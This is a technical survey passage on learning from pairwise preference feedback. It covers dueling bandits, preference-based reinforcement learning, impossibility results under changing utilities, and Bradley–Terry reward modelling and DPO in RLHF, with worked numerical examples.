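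Dueling-EXP3, the algorithm for simple adversarial duels, draws its two options independently. In a sequential problem, independent draws would change which pairs the learner shows and therefore where it goes next. For example, a policy that shows (1, 1) half the time and (2, 2) the other half never shows (1, 2), but independent draws would show it a quarter of the time. Tsuchiya and colleagues instead restrict the learner to policies that give each of the K² ordered pairs a probability of at least ρ/K² in every state. The learner can then treat a fraction ρ of its choices as uniform draws without altering the policy.

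One uniform draw in state s gives unbiased estimates for all K options. The option on the left gets K(o − 1), where o is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and the others get zero. On average this is the Borda score minus 1. To correct for how rarely it makes such draws, the learner divides by their probability, ρq(s). The expected squares of the estimates can then be as large as K/(ρq(s)), which is enormous for a state that it seldom reaches. In the entropy bound, however, each square has a weight of q(s, a), and the q(s) cancels. The regret is at most

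H ln(SK²)/η + ηSKT/(2ρ) + ρH²T.

The last term arises because each of the H steps draws a random pair with probability ρ, and one such pair can spoil up to H steps. Choosing ρ and η to balance the three terms gives the rate in the lower bound.

The second algorithm updates each state's probabilities over pairs by exponential weights, which is mirror descent with negative entropy. Its estimate of Qₜ combines a uniform duel in the current state with estimated losses from the rest of the trajectory. A bonus lowers the apparent loss of pairs that lead to rarely visited states, where the estimates are least reliable. The algorithm avoids the convex optimization problem and ran faster in small experiments.

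The leading rates below are for ten steps, 50 states, five options and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The loss in an episode is at most 10.

| Result with known dynamics | Rate | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 0.63 |
| Occupancy measures | (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 0.63 |
| Separate updates in each state | (H⁴SK³)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 3.97 |

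The bound for separate updates also has a term of order √T, which adds about 2.7 per episode at this size. Both algorithms have versions for unknown dynamics. The extra regret is lower-order as T grows, as Tsuchiya and colleagues note, but for occupancy measures one of the extra terms is HS⁴K². That term is about 1.6 billion here, so the bound guarantees nothing until roughly 156 million episodes.

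### Contests between policies

A Borda score depends on which options are on the list. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, use a benchmark closer to the von Neumann winner. In their Markov decision contest, M is the margin by which one state–action pair is preferable to another. They compare two policies by taking a random moment from a long run of each and averaging the margin. The best policy has an average margin of at least zero against every other. If M is a win probability minus one half, this criterion would choose B over A in the earlier example, because the link is applied before averaging.

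Under a mild condition on the dynamics, some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any history-dependent policy. With 50 states and five actions, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ deterministic policies, but a linear program that uses occupancy measures can find the best mixture of them exactly with only 301 variables.

Larger problems need an approximate method, and Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round the learner scores every state–action pair by its average margin against a random moment from its own current policy. It treats these scores as rewards, computes the long-run value Q(s, a), and uses that value to update each state's action probabilities by exponential weights. After N rounds, no policy beats the averaged policy by more than

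4M_max τ √(ln A/N),

where M_max is the largest margin and τ here measures how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. With margins of up to ½, τ = 10 and four actions, 10,000 rounds bring this down to 0.24, compared with a largest possible value of 0.5. The learner has to average the occupancy measures and not the action probabilities, for the same reason as in the left-and-right example, and the guarantee does not cover the last policy.

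The theorem takes M as given and assumes exact values of Q, so it does not establish how many human answers the learner would need. In experiments on 13 simulated control tasks, with up to 2,048 steps each, Colaço Carr and colleagues compared a neural-network version with an earlier self-play method. The new method's confidence interval lay above or overlapped with the earlier method's in 12 tasks, and from this they conclude that it learns significantly more efficiently. Overlapping intervals are weak support for that claim. In 11 of the tasks the preferences came from an ordinary reward, so only two tested preferences that no reward can represent.

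### Demonstrations and earlier preferences

A learner with no prior data spends many of its duels on bad policies. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses n expert demonstrations to narrow the search. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first fits a policy that imitates the expert and estimates the dynamics from the same data. It then considers only policies whose trajectory distributions are within a distance proportional to 1/√n of the imitating policy's. Within this set, it chooses pairs for the judge in much the same way as Dueling RL.

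The regret is of order

√(T log(1 + T/n)) + √(T/(nγ)),

up to logarithms, where γ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits anything. For 10,000 duels and γ = 0.01, this gives about 315 with 100 demonstrations, 93 with 10,000 and 11 with a million, ignoring constants. The constants matter a great deal, however. With 50 states, five actions and ten steps, the formula for the radius needs tens of millions of demonstrations before the ball excludes any policy at all. Simulated control tasks were kinder, and BRIDGE had lower regret there than either imitation or online preference learning alone.

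The theory also assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy. With enough demonstrations, imitation alone would then find that policy, so the judge only makes up for having too few. If the expert is good but not optimal, a small ball around the expert's policy may exclude the best one. Macuglia and colleagues define the preference between two policies by applying the link to their mean scores, as in Dueling RL. They describe this as the average preference, but the example of A and B shows that the two can differ.

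*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* allows for an imperfect expert. Its method also uses posterior sampling, but is designed to identify the best policy at the end and doesn't count regret during learning. When rewards are attached to states and actions, the learner can sample a possible world and find the best policy for it by ordinary planning, so it doesn't need to search through pairs of policies.

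Recorded duels can supply the starting distribution for such a method. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the algorithm warmPref-PS multiplies the prior probability of each possible set of utilities by the probability that it would have produced the recorded choices. Suppose that the utility of option A minus that of option B is either 1 or −1, with even odds. Under the logistic link, each win for A multiplies the odds that A is better by e, or about 2.7, and each loss divides them by the same factor. After four recorded wins and one loss, the learner starts with a 95 per cent probability that A is better. The algorithm is for bandits, where the learner picks one option at a time, so it doesn't have to divide the credit for a win among the steps of an episode.

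## Utilities that change every round: the impossibility result of 2021 and the mirror-descent bounds that followed

A website that tunes one setting for all its visitors is judged in each round by a different visitor with different utilities. The natural benchmark is the fixed setting with the highest total utility over the run. A learner that sees only which setting won each duel may be unable to find that benchmark setting, because a narrow loss and a large one produce the same bit.

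### When the bit carries only a sign

Suppose option A's utility is 1 lower than option B's in a random 70 per cent of rounds and 10 higher in the rest. Its average advantage is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, so A is the better choice. If A's utility is only 1 higher in the rest, its average advantage is −0.4 and B is the better choice. A judge who always picks the option with the higher utility chooses A in 30 per cent of duels in both cases. Random mistakes don't help distinguish the cases if they are equally likely whatever the utility gap. If the judge makes mistakes in 10 per cent of duels, A wins 34 per cent in both cases.

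Saha and colleagues proved the general impossibility result in 2021, in *Dueling Convex Optimization*. Their judge picks the option with the lower loss with probability ½ + ν, where ν doesn't depend on the size of the difference. They build two problems in which the same option wins 99 per cent of noiseless duels. In the first, its average loss is 0.01 and its rival's is 0.0099, so the rival is slightly better. In the second, the usual winner's rare loss is 0.1 instead of 1, which lowers its average loss to 0.001 and makes it the better option. The feedback is identical in the two problems, so no algorithm can identify the best option in both.

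The theorem is about identifying the best option, and Saha and colleagues listed regret guarantees as future work in their conference slides. But the example with A and B also gives a bound on regret. Let p be the expected share of places in which the learner shows A. This share is the same whether A or B is better, because the duels look the same in both cases. The average regret per round is 2.3(1 − p) if A is better and 0.4p if B is better. For any p, at least one of these is 0.34 or more, so in one of the two cases the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 3,400.

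The impossibility still holds when options are added between A and B, even if utilities are linear, the simplest convex case. For example, B can sit at 0 and A at 1 on a line, with the utility of a point x equal to θx, where θ is −1 in 70 per cent of rounds and either always 10 or always 1 in the rest. In both cases, of any two points, the one nearer A wins 30 per cent of noiseless duels, however close together they are.

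With a fixed function, a sign is enough because it always gives a descent direction. When the function changes, the signs amount to a majority vote on which way to move, and a majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. Sparring can still achieve low regret against changing preferences because its benchmark is the share of duels won, and B would score higher on that measure in both cases.

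### What a smooth link changes

A logistic link makes large differences show up in the win rate. When A's wins are by 10, it wins

0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 1.000 = 0.488

of its duels, compared with 0.408 when they are by 1. The two cases now look different, but A still loses more than half its duels in the case where it is better.

More data would not correct this error. If A is worse than B by 1 in 68.4 per cent of rounds and better by 10 in the rest, it wins half its duels even though its average advantage is about 2.5. If A and B swap roles, B has that advantage, but each option still wins half the duels. A learner that can show only these two options cannot tell the two cases apart, so its regret must be at least 1.2 per round in one of them.

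*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) proves a similar result for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The model divides utilities by a temperature, so a judge with a low temperature rarely ranks a worse option above a better one. For any temperature up to a certain constant, some sequence of utilities forces regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. The proof uses two sequences that produce the same rankings on average, but low regret on one means high regret on the other. One remedy is to assume that the total change in utilities grows more slowly than T. A learner could then collect many comparisons while the utilities stay nearly the same.

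The other way out is to compare points that are close together. Over a short range the logistic link is almost a straight line, so averaging over rounds hardly distorts the result. In the example on the line, where θ is −1 or 10, the average slope is 2.3. If the learner treats the link as linear, it would infer these slopes:

| Distance between the points | Wins for the point nearer A | Inferred slope |
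|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 55.2% | 2.07 |
| 0.01 | 50.6% | 2.30 |

So a smooth link avoids the impossibility if there are intermediate options to compare, although the signal is weaker. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 560 duels are enough to find the right direction with 95 per cent probability at a distance of 0.1, but the same guarantee takes about 45,000 at 0.01.

### "Competing in the Dark" and "Dueling in the Dark"

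The methods for changing utilities build on SCRiBLe, an algorithm that Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin introduced in 2008 in *Competing in the Dark*. In their problem, the learner picks a point y from a convex set in d dimensions and sees its loss ⟨θ, y⟩, and an adversary may change θ in every round. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (2026) restates the algorithm.

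The learner keeps a centre x and plays

y = x + Aμ,

where μ is a random unit vector. The matrix A is the inverse square root of the second-derivative matrix of a self-concordant barrier, so y lies on the Dikin ellipsoid around x and never leaves the set. The estimate of θ is

d ⟨θ, y⟩ A⁻¹μ.

The part of the loss that comes from x averages to zero because μ and −μ are equally likely. The rest averages to dA⁻¹E[μμᵀ]Aθ, which equals θ because E[μμᵀ] is the identity matrix divided by d. The next centre minimizes the barrier plus η times the total estimated loss. With a constant step size, this is a form of mirror descent.

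Each estimate is multiplied by the observed loss, so a difference of 10 counts ten times as much as a difference of 1. The learner observes no loss in a duel, and the size of a difference affects only how often each side wins.

*Self-Concordant Perturbations for Linear Bandits* (2025) reports that SCRiBLe's regret is of order d√(ϑT log T), where ϑ is the barrier's parameter. For a ball, ϑ can be 1, which gives d√(T log T). For a cube, ϑ is at least d, which adds a factor of √d, as in Kumagai's bound.

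In *Dueling in the Dark* (2024), Saha, Theobald and Efroni claimed nearly the same rate for duels. The utilities are linear and may change adversarially, the judge's link function is a sigmoid, and the learner uses mirror descent. The claimed regret is Õ(d√T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the regret would be about 10,000, or 0.01 per round, if constants are ignored too.

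The work was a poster at the Optimization for ML workshop, whose page has only an abstract, without the algorithm, the set of options or the proof, so the bound is best treated as an unverified claim. The title, the linear setting and the rate all suggest a version of SCRiBLe that replaces the observed loss with the outcome of a duel. According to the abstract, the main difficulty is this replacement, which requires estimating the gradient from preferences alone. If the method uses an ordinary barrier, the bound probably has the extra factor of √d for sets such as a cube.

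The abstract also claims a gain from making B comparisons in each round. The regret becomes

Õ( (d/√min{B, d}) √T ).

In 100 dimensions over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 10,000 for one comparison per round, 2,000 for 25 and 1,000 for 100. Making more than 100 comparisons per round doesn't lower it further. Batching reduces the number of rounds needed but not the total number of comparisons. With 25 comparisons per round, 10,000 rounds use 250,000 comparisons and give an average regret of 0.2. A learner making one comparison per round would need 250,000 rounds to reach the same average. Needing fewer rounds could still be valuable if each round involves a computationally heavy update to a model.

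One would expect a factor of √B from averaging B independent estimates, since this divides their variance by B. But averaging doesn't explain why the gain should stop at B = d, because the average keeps getting more accurate as B grows if all the comparisons concern the same utilities and their noise is independent. The abstract gives no reason for the limit. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) had already studied batches for a fixed function, where each bit gives only a sign.

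### A gradient estimate from one duel

In August 2026, Lu, Jadav and colleagues gave a derivation with full proofs in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*. They allow the convex loss fₜ to change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. They measure regret in the losses themselves, averaged over the two points shown.

Let w be the learner's current point, u a random unit vector and A a symmetric matrix that sets how far to explore in each direction. The judge compares w + δAu with w − δAu. Let o be 1 if w + δAu wins and −1 if it loses. The gradient estimate is

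ĝ = −(d/(2γδ)) o A⁻¹u.

Here γ is the slope of the transfer function ρ = 2σ − 1 at zero, and it equals ½ for a logistic link. The learner must know γ, and γ must be positive. This excludes links that are flat at zero, which the fixed-function theory allows.

If the link is linear and the loss is linear with gradient g, the average of o for a given u is −2γδ⟨g, Au⟩. The factor 2γδ cancels, and the average estimate is dA⁻¹E[uuᵀ]Ag = g, by the same calculation as for SCRiBLe.

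A single estimate is extremely noisy. If A is the identity matrix, its length is always d/(2γδ). With two dimensions, a logistic link and δ = 0.1, that is

2/(2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 20,

even if the true gradient has length 1 or less. For a fixed loss, the learner would have to average about 40,000 estimates to bring the typical error down to 0.1. Doubling δ would halve the length, but the curvature of the link would then matter more.

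To measure that effect, Lu and colleagues use the same surface-to-interior identity as Kumagai. If v is a random point inside the unit ball, then for any reasonably smooth function h,

d E[h(u)u] = E[∇h(v)].

They apply it to h(v) = ρ(Δ(v)), where Δ(v) = fₜ(w + δAv) − fₜ(w − δAv). The chain rule brings out a factor 2δA, which cancels the A⁻¹/(2δ) in the estimate and leaves

E[ĝ] = (1/γ) E[ρ′(Δ(v)) m(v)],

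where m(v) is the average of the gradients at w + δAv and w − δAv. If ρ′ equalled γ everywhere, the average estimate would be the average gradient in the region around w. With a logistic link, ρ′ is smaller when the difference in loss is large, so steep losses count for too little. This is the bias that the link introduces.

With A equal to the identity, the length of the bias is at most

(2d/(d + 1)) · MG²δ/γ,

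where G bounds the slope of the losses and M bounds the second derivative of ρ. In the two-dimensional example with G = 1, that is about 0.051. The link is symmetric, so the second derivative of ρ is zero at the origin. If its third derivative is also bounded, the bias is proportional to δ² instead of δ, and the bound falls to 0.005. For a linear loss of slope 1, the actual bias is about 0.0025.

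Lu and colleagues cancel A⁻¹ first, so their bound on the bias shrinks as the tests get shorter. This order matters near the edge of the set, where a barrier forces very short tests and A⁻¹ becomes very large. A more obvious proof, which replaces the link by a straight line and then bounds the error, would multiply that error by A⁻¹.

### From estimates to regret

The simplest method uses the same δ in every direction and passes ĝ to an ordinary gradient-based algorithm. With gradient descent, on a set of diameter D, the expected regret is at most

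(3/2) D · (d/(2γδ)) √T + CδT,

for a constant C that covers the bias, the cost of showing perturbed points and the need to stay a distance δ from the edge. Choosing δ proportional to T^(−1/4) makes both terms of order T^(3/4). This is the same exponent as in the 2009 duelling algorithm, and also the one that Flaxman and others obtained in 2005 for learners that see the loss at a single point.

If every loss is strongly convex with a known minimum curvature α, the learner can add the quadratic (α/2)‖w − wₜ‖² to its linear estimate of the loss. Gradient descent with steps of 1/(αt) then has regret of order (log T)/δ² on the estimates, rather than √T/δ. Choosing δ to balance this against CδT gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

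Lu and colleagues also consider benchmarks that suit changing preferences better than a single fixed point. One requires low regret over every interval of the run, against the best point for that interval. Another compares the learner with a moving sequence of points whose total movement is P. The leading rates are:

| Losses | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Best fixed point, over the run or any interval | T^(3/4) |
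| Convex | Moving sequence | T^(3/4) √(1 + P/D) |
| Strongly convex | Best fixed point | T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3) |
| Strongly convex | Best fixed point in any interval | T^(2/3) (log T)^(2/3) |
| Convex and smooth | Best fixed point | T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3) |
| Convex, smooth and strongly convex | Best fixed point | √(T log T) |

The interval bound depends on the length of the whole run, so it guarantees nothing for short intervals. In a run of a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, so, ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative for intervals shorter than that.

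The method for a moving benchmark doesn't require P as an input. It runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes (eleven for a million rounds) and shifts weight towards the copies that do well. All the copies use the same duel in each round. If the best point jumps from one side of the set to the other k times, P is kD and the regret is of order T^(3/4)√(1 + k). The average regret still goes to zero if k grows more slowly than √T. Shiyin Lu and others had obtained a similar rate in 2022 by extending the 2009 algorithm, but for regret in win probabilities rather than in losses.

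### The barrier method for smooth losses

The last two rows of the table come from a method closer to SCRiBLe. Let Φ be a self-concordant barrier with parameter ν. In round t the learner computes

H = ∇²Φ(wₜ) + ηαt I and A = H^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and α is zero if the losses are not strongly convex. It runs the duel between wₜ + δAu and wₜ − δAu, forms ĝ as before, and adds the new estimate, including the quadratic when α is positive, to the sum of the earlier ones. The next point minimizes Φ plus η times this sum. The learner can compute H before the duel, because the outcome affects only the linear part of the estimated loss.

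Relative to the curvature in H, the squared length of the estimate is always d²/(4γ²δ²), no matter how close the learner is to the edge. The regret is at most

ν log(T + 1)/η + ηd²T/(2γ²δ²) + C′δ² Σ E[aₜ²] + GD,

where aₜ is the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid that A describes. The constant C′ is

L + 2M₃G³D/γ,

where L limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes and M₃ bounds the third derivative of ρ.

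For losses that are smooth but not strongly convex, aₜ may stay as large as the set allows, so the third term is of order δ²T. With the best choice of η, the first two terms are of order √T/δ, up to logarithms. Balancing these against the third term requires δ of order T^(−1/6) and gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Strong convexity adds curvature to H in every round and shrinks the ellipsoid, so aₜ² is at most 1/(ηαt). The sum of aₜ² then grows only logarithmically, δ can stay constant, and the regret is of order √(T log T). Hazan and Levy introduced this technique in 2014 for learners that see loss values, Kumagai used it for duels over a fixed cost, and the new result applies it to losses that change in every round.

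### Linear utilities under a logistic link

*Dueling in the Dark* claims √T regret for linear utilities, which are perfectly smooth but have no curvature. The general theorem of Lu and colleagues gives only about T^(2/3) for them under a logistic link. Since L is zero, the whole difference comes from the link's term in C′.

For a linear loss, the two gradients in m(v) are the same, so the average estimate is

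E[ĝ] = cₜ gₜ, where cₜ = (1/γ) E[ρ′(2δ⟨gₜ, Av⟩)].

The estimate therefore points in the right direction on average but is too short. If cₜ were the same in every round, the shortening would only change the effective step size. But cₜ is smaller for steeper utilities, and one duel doesn't give the learner enough information about the steepness to correct for this.

Suppose that options lie on a line and utility rises with slope 10 in 10 per cent of rounds and falls with slope 1 in the others. The average slope is 0.1, so the learner should move up. With δ = 0.1 in every duel, the average estimate is 7.62 when the slope is 10 and −0.997 when it is −1, which gives

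0.1 × 7.62 − 0.9 × 0.997 = −0.135.

The learner moves down, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Reducing δ to 0.05 gives an average of 0.025, which has the right sign, but an adversary could then choose an average slope closer to zero. So with this estimator, δ has to shrink as the run gets longer, which increases the noise.

With a linear link, cₜ is 1 and C′ is zero for linear losses. The learner can keep δ constant, and the barrier method then has regret of order √(T log T). For linear losses of slope at most 1 on a disc of radius 1, with γ = ½, the bounds give these values for the average regret per round:

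| Duels | Gradient descent, logistic link | Barrier method, logistic link | Barrier method, linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| 100 million | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.0049 |
| 10 billion | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |

After a million duels, the barrier hardly improves the guarantee for the logistic link, while a linear link would make the guarantee about seven times better.

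A better estimator could probably close most of this gap. For linear losses, the bias is proportional to δ² plus smaller terms. If ĝ(δ) is the estimate at distance δ, the combination

(4/3) ĝ(δ/2) − (1/3) ĝ(δ)

cancels the δ² part. This is Richardson extrapolation, a standard method in numerical analysis. It doesn't require two duels in the same round, because the learner can choose one of the two distances by a coin toss and double that estimate's weight. In the example with slopes of 10 and −1 and δ = 0.1, the combined estimate averages 0.078, which has the right sign and is close to the true 0.1.

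The remaining bias is of order δ⁴. Balancing δ⁴T against √T/δ gives regret of order T^(3/5), and combining more distances brings the exponent closer to ½ but makes the constants larger. This argument is a sketch, not a published theorem. It needs a link with enough bounded derivatives, which the logistic and Gaussian links have. It makes the claimed √T rate plausible, but the abstract of *Dueling in the Dark* doesn't explain how its estimator deals with the link, so the claim can't be checked against this reasoning.

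For general convex losses, learners that see loss values can achieve regret of order √T with efficient Newton-type methods, as Lu and colleagues note, but those methods also estimate second derivatives from the values. Lu and colleagues' duelling bound for convex losses without smoothness or strong convexity is weaker, at T^(3/4).

### How much depends on the utility staying fixed

A curved link causes much less trouble if the utility stays fixed. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies a fixed reward function under the Bradley–Terry model and concludes that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards. Its algorithm, GINOP, fits the reward function to all past duels by maximum likelihood. It then chooses the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference.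 The bonus is zero for two identical options, which discourages uninformative duels.

Earlier bounds for this kind of problem, such as the one for Dueling RL, often multiplied the leading term by κ, the reciprocal of the link function's smallest slope. In GINOP's bound, κ multiplies only a term that grows more slowly than the leading √T term.

This approach assumes that every past duel reflects the same utility function. In the example where A is better by 2.3 on average but wins only 48.8 per cent of its duels, maximum likelihood would estimate A's advantage as −0.05. That is the single value that best fits the results, but it identifies the wrong option as better.

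Changing judges can cause the same kind of error even when all the tests are short. Lu and colleagues allow the losses to change but assume one link, with a known slope, for every round. Suppose that raising a setting helps 60 per cent of users and hurts the other 40 per cent by the same amount, so that it is worth raising. If the users it helps answer half as sensitively, their duels count for half as much in the estimate, and

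0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1,

so the learner lowers the setting. A smaller δ doesn't help, because duels alone cannot distinguish a sensitive judge from one with strong preferences. The learner would need separate information about each judge's reliability.

Lu and colleagues suggest tuning a language model's decoding parameter, which controls how it picks each word, by comparing two nearby values. But a judge would read one sampled response from each setting, not see the setting's average quality, so the two responses can differ greatly in utility however close the settings are.

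## Learning a reward model from comparisons in RLHF: which guarantees carry over

In RLHF, the judge compares two responses, and the reward model scores each response rather than the policy that produced it. Each duel therefore compares the same items whose utilities the learner wants to estimate. If a single, unchanging reward function describes all the judges, the theory of duels with fixed utilities applies, and regret of order √T is possible. The weakness of this guarantee is its constants, which depend on how many features the reward has and how lopsided the preferences are.

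### Responses as arms

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sets up the correspondence formally. The prompt is the first state of an episode, each token the language model writes is an action, and the next state is the text so far plus that token. This transition is deterministic and known, so the learner has no dynamics to estimate, and a finished response is both a trajectory and a bandit arm. Its total reward lies between 0 and R_max, and the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

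As in Dueling RL, theorists usually assume that the reward is linear in a vector φ of d known features, r = ⟨φ, θ⟩, with unknown weights θ. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a pretrained language model without its last layer as φ, so that θ serves as the last layer's weights.

Bose and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem and a KL penalty strength for which the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least order d/√n after n comparisons. This lower bound holds for a fixed dataset when n is at least d², and also for a learner that requests new comparisons as it goes.

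Li and colleagues use 4,096 features in their experiments. Ignoring constants, reducing d/√n to 0.1 would take about 1.7 billion comparisons, while UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they mainly use, has about 64,000 prompts. Yet RLHF works with datasets of that size. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, point to large models that improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or a few thousand training steps. The rewards that matter in practice probably vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions, but the theorems don't assume this, so their bounds still depend on the full number of features.

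### Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward

Let z be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log loss of a candidate θ on this duel is

−y ln σ(⟨z, θ⟩) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(⟨z, θ⟩)).

Maximum likelihood chooses the θ with the lowest total loss over all the duels. The gradient for one duel is (σ(⟨z, θ⟩) − y) z, which is the predicted probability of a win minus the outcome, multiplied by the feature difference. The matrix of second derivatives, σ′ z zᵀ, is positive semidefinite, so the loss is convex in the reward weights θ, even though the S-shaped link σ made the problem non-convex when the learner was searching over options.

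For a single pair of responses, if A beats B in 73 of 100 duels, the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27), or 0.99. The standard error is about 1/√(nσ′) for n duels, where σ′ is the slope of the link at the true difference. For a difference of 1 the slope is 0.197, so 100 duels give an error of about 0.23. The same accuracy takes about 3,000 duels for a difference of 5 and about 433,000 for a difference of 10. At a difference of 10, the worse response will almost certainly win none of 100 duels, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is then infinite. The theory therefore confines θ to a ball of known radius.

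An algorithm with a guarantee also needs a confidence set, a region that contains the true θ with high probability. Write ‖x‖_V for √(xᵀVx), where V is the sum of z zᵀ over past duels plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Earlier analyses of maximum likelihood, as Li and colleagues summarize them, show that the estimate lies within

κ√d

of the true θ in this measure, up to logarithmic factors. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that many duels have tested and wide in the others. Here κ is again the reciprocal of the link's smallest slope. For a logistic link and rewards that differ by at most D, it equals 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

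| Largest difference in reward | κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 22,028 | 148 |

The factor arises because duels provide information about win probabilities, and an error of ε in a win probability can mean an error of up to κε in the reward. But the bound applies this worst case to every duel, including duels between nearly equal responses, where the slope is close to ¼.

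Li and colleagues instead measure distance with a matrix H that weights each z zᵀ by the slope at that duel's estimated difference. The radius in this measure is of order √d, with no factor of κ. Since H is at least V/κ, converting back to the old measure gives a radius of order √(κd) instead of κ√d. For differences of up to 10, the factor multiplying √d falls from 22,000 to 148.

### Lopsided comparisons

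A factor of 148 is still large, and it grows exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that this matters in practice because one response often beats another with probability close to 1. This can happen, for example, when a question has an objectively correct answer. Under Bradley–Terry, a win probability that close to 1 implies a very wide range of rewards.

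Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 10, 9 and 0. A loses about 4.5 of every 100,000 comparisons with C, and B loses about 12, so telling A from B by these results would take roughly 75,000 comparisons for each. In direct comparisons, A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 28 comparisons are enough to identify the better one with 95 per cent probability. Choosing the best response requires establishing that C is bad, but not whether it is worse by 9 or by 10. Once a learner's new responses are good, each comparison with a weak model's response provides almost no information.

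This makes it plausible that a better choice of duels could remove the exponential factor. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* says earlier researchers had conjectured that the factor might be unavoidable for online RLHF. Its abstract describes its algorithm, SE-POPO, as the first with a sample complexity polynomial in the range of rewards, and reports that SE-POPO needed fewer samples than the methods it was tested against, with or without deliberate exploration. GINOP, an algorithm for fixed rewards, makes the same kind of improvement to regret bounds by keeping κ out of the leading term.

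### The KL-penalized optimum as one mirror step

After fitting the reward, the developers train the policy to maximize average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, write ρ(a) for the reference policy's probability of response a, and define

π\*(a) = ρ(a) e^(r(a)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(a) e^(r(a)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/ρ(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for any policy π into

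β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The formula is the exponential-weights update with the reward as a negative loss, the reference policy as the starting point and 1/β as the step size. For example, let the reference policy give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let their rewards be 0, 1 and 2:

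| β | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With β = 1, the best response isn't the most likely one, because the reference policy rarely produces it. If the developers adopt the new policy as the reference and repeat the step with the same rewards, the exponents add. Ten steps with β = 1 produce the same policy as one step with β = 0.1, so replacing the reference policy during training weakens the penalty.

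A reward model can score any response, including those that no judge has seen, so in the policy step the learner has full information about the estimated rewards, unlike in bandit learning. This removes the very large factor √K, but the reward model's scores may be wrong. Developers also can't compute Z, a sum over every possible response, so they approximate the exact mirror step by gradient training of the language model. The guarantee covers the exact step and doesn't extend to a training run that stops short of it.

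Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, uses the same formula in reverse. Two responses to one prompt share the same Z, so it cancels from the difference of their rewards. As Bose and colleagues set out, one can then put

β ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) − β ln(π(a′)/ρ(a′))

in place of the reward difference in the log loss and fit the policy directly to the judges' choices, with no separate reward model. If β is 0.1 and the judges prefer a to a′ 73.1 per cent of the time, the fitted policy must multiply the odds of a against a′ by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That sounds drastic, but if a has 100 tokens, it amounts to making each of them 10.5 per cent more likely.

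### Mirror descent on the reward parameters

Li and colleagues instead use mirror descent to update the reward weights θ, and these updates don't involve the policy. An online learner that refits θ by maximum likelihood after every comparison must reprocess all the earlier data each time. At round t, this takes time of order t log t and storage of order t. Their method uses each comparison once and then discards it.

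Let gₜ be the gradient of the log loss for the newest duel at the current estimate θₜ, and let H be a fixed multiple of the identity matrix plus the second-derivative matrices of the earlier duels. The learner adds η times the newest duel's second-derivative matrix to H, calls the result H̃ and computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η H̃⁻¹ gₜ.

If this point lies outside the permitted ball, the learner takes the nearest point inside it, with distances measured by H̃. It then adds the newest duel's second-derivative matrix, recalculated at θₜ₊₁, to H. The regularizer is ½‖θ‖² in the norm defined by H̃, so the step is mirror descent with a regularizer that changes every round, as in Kumagai's algorithm.

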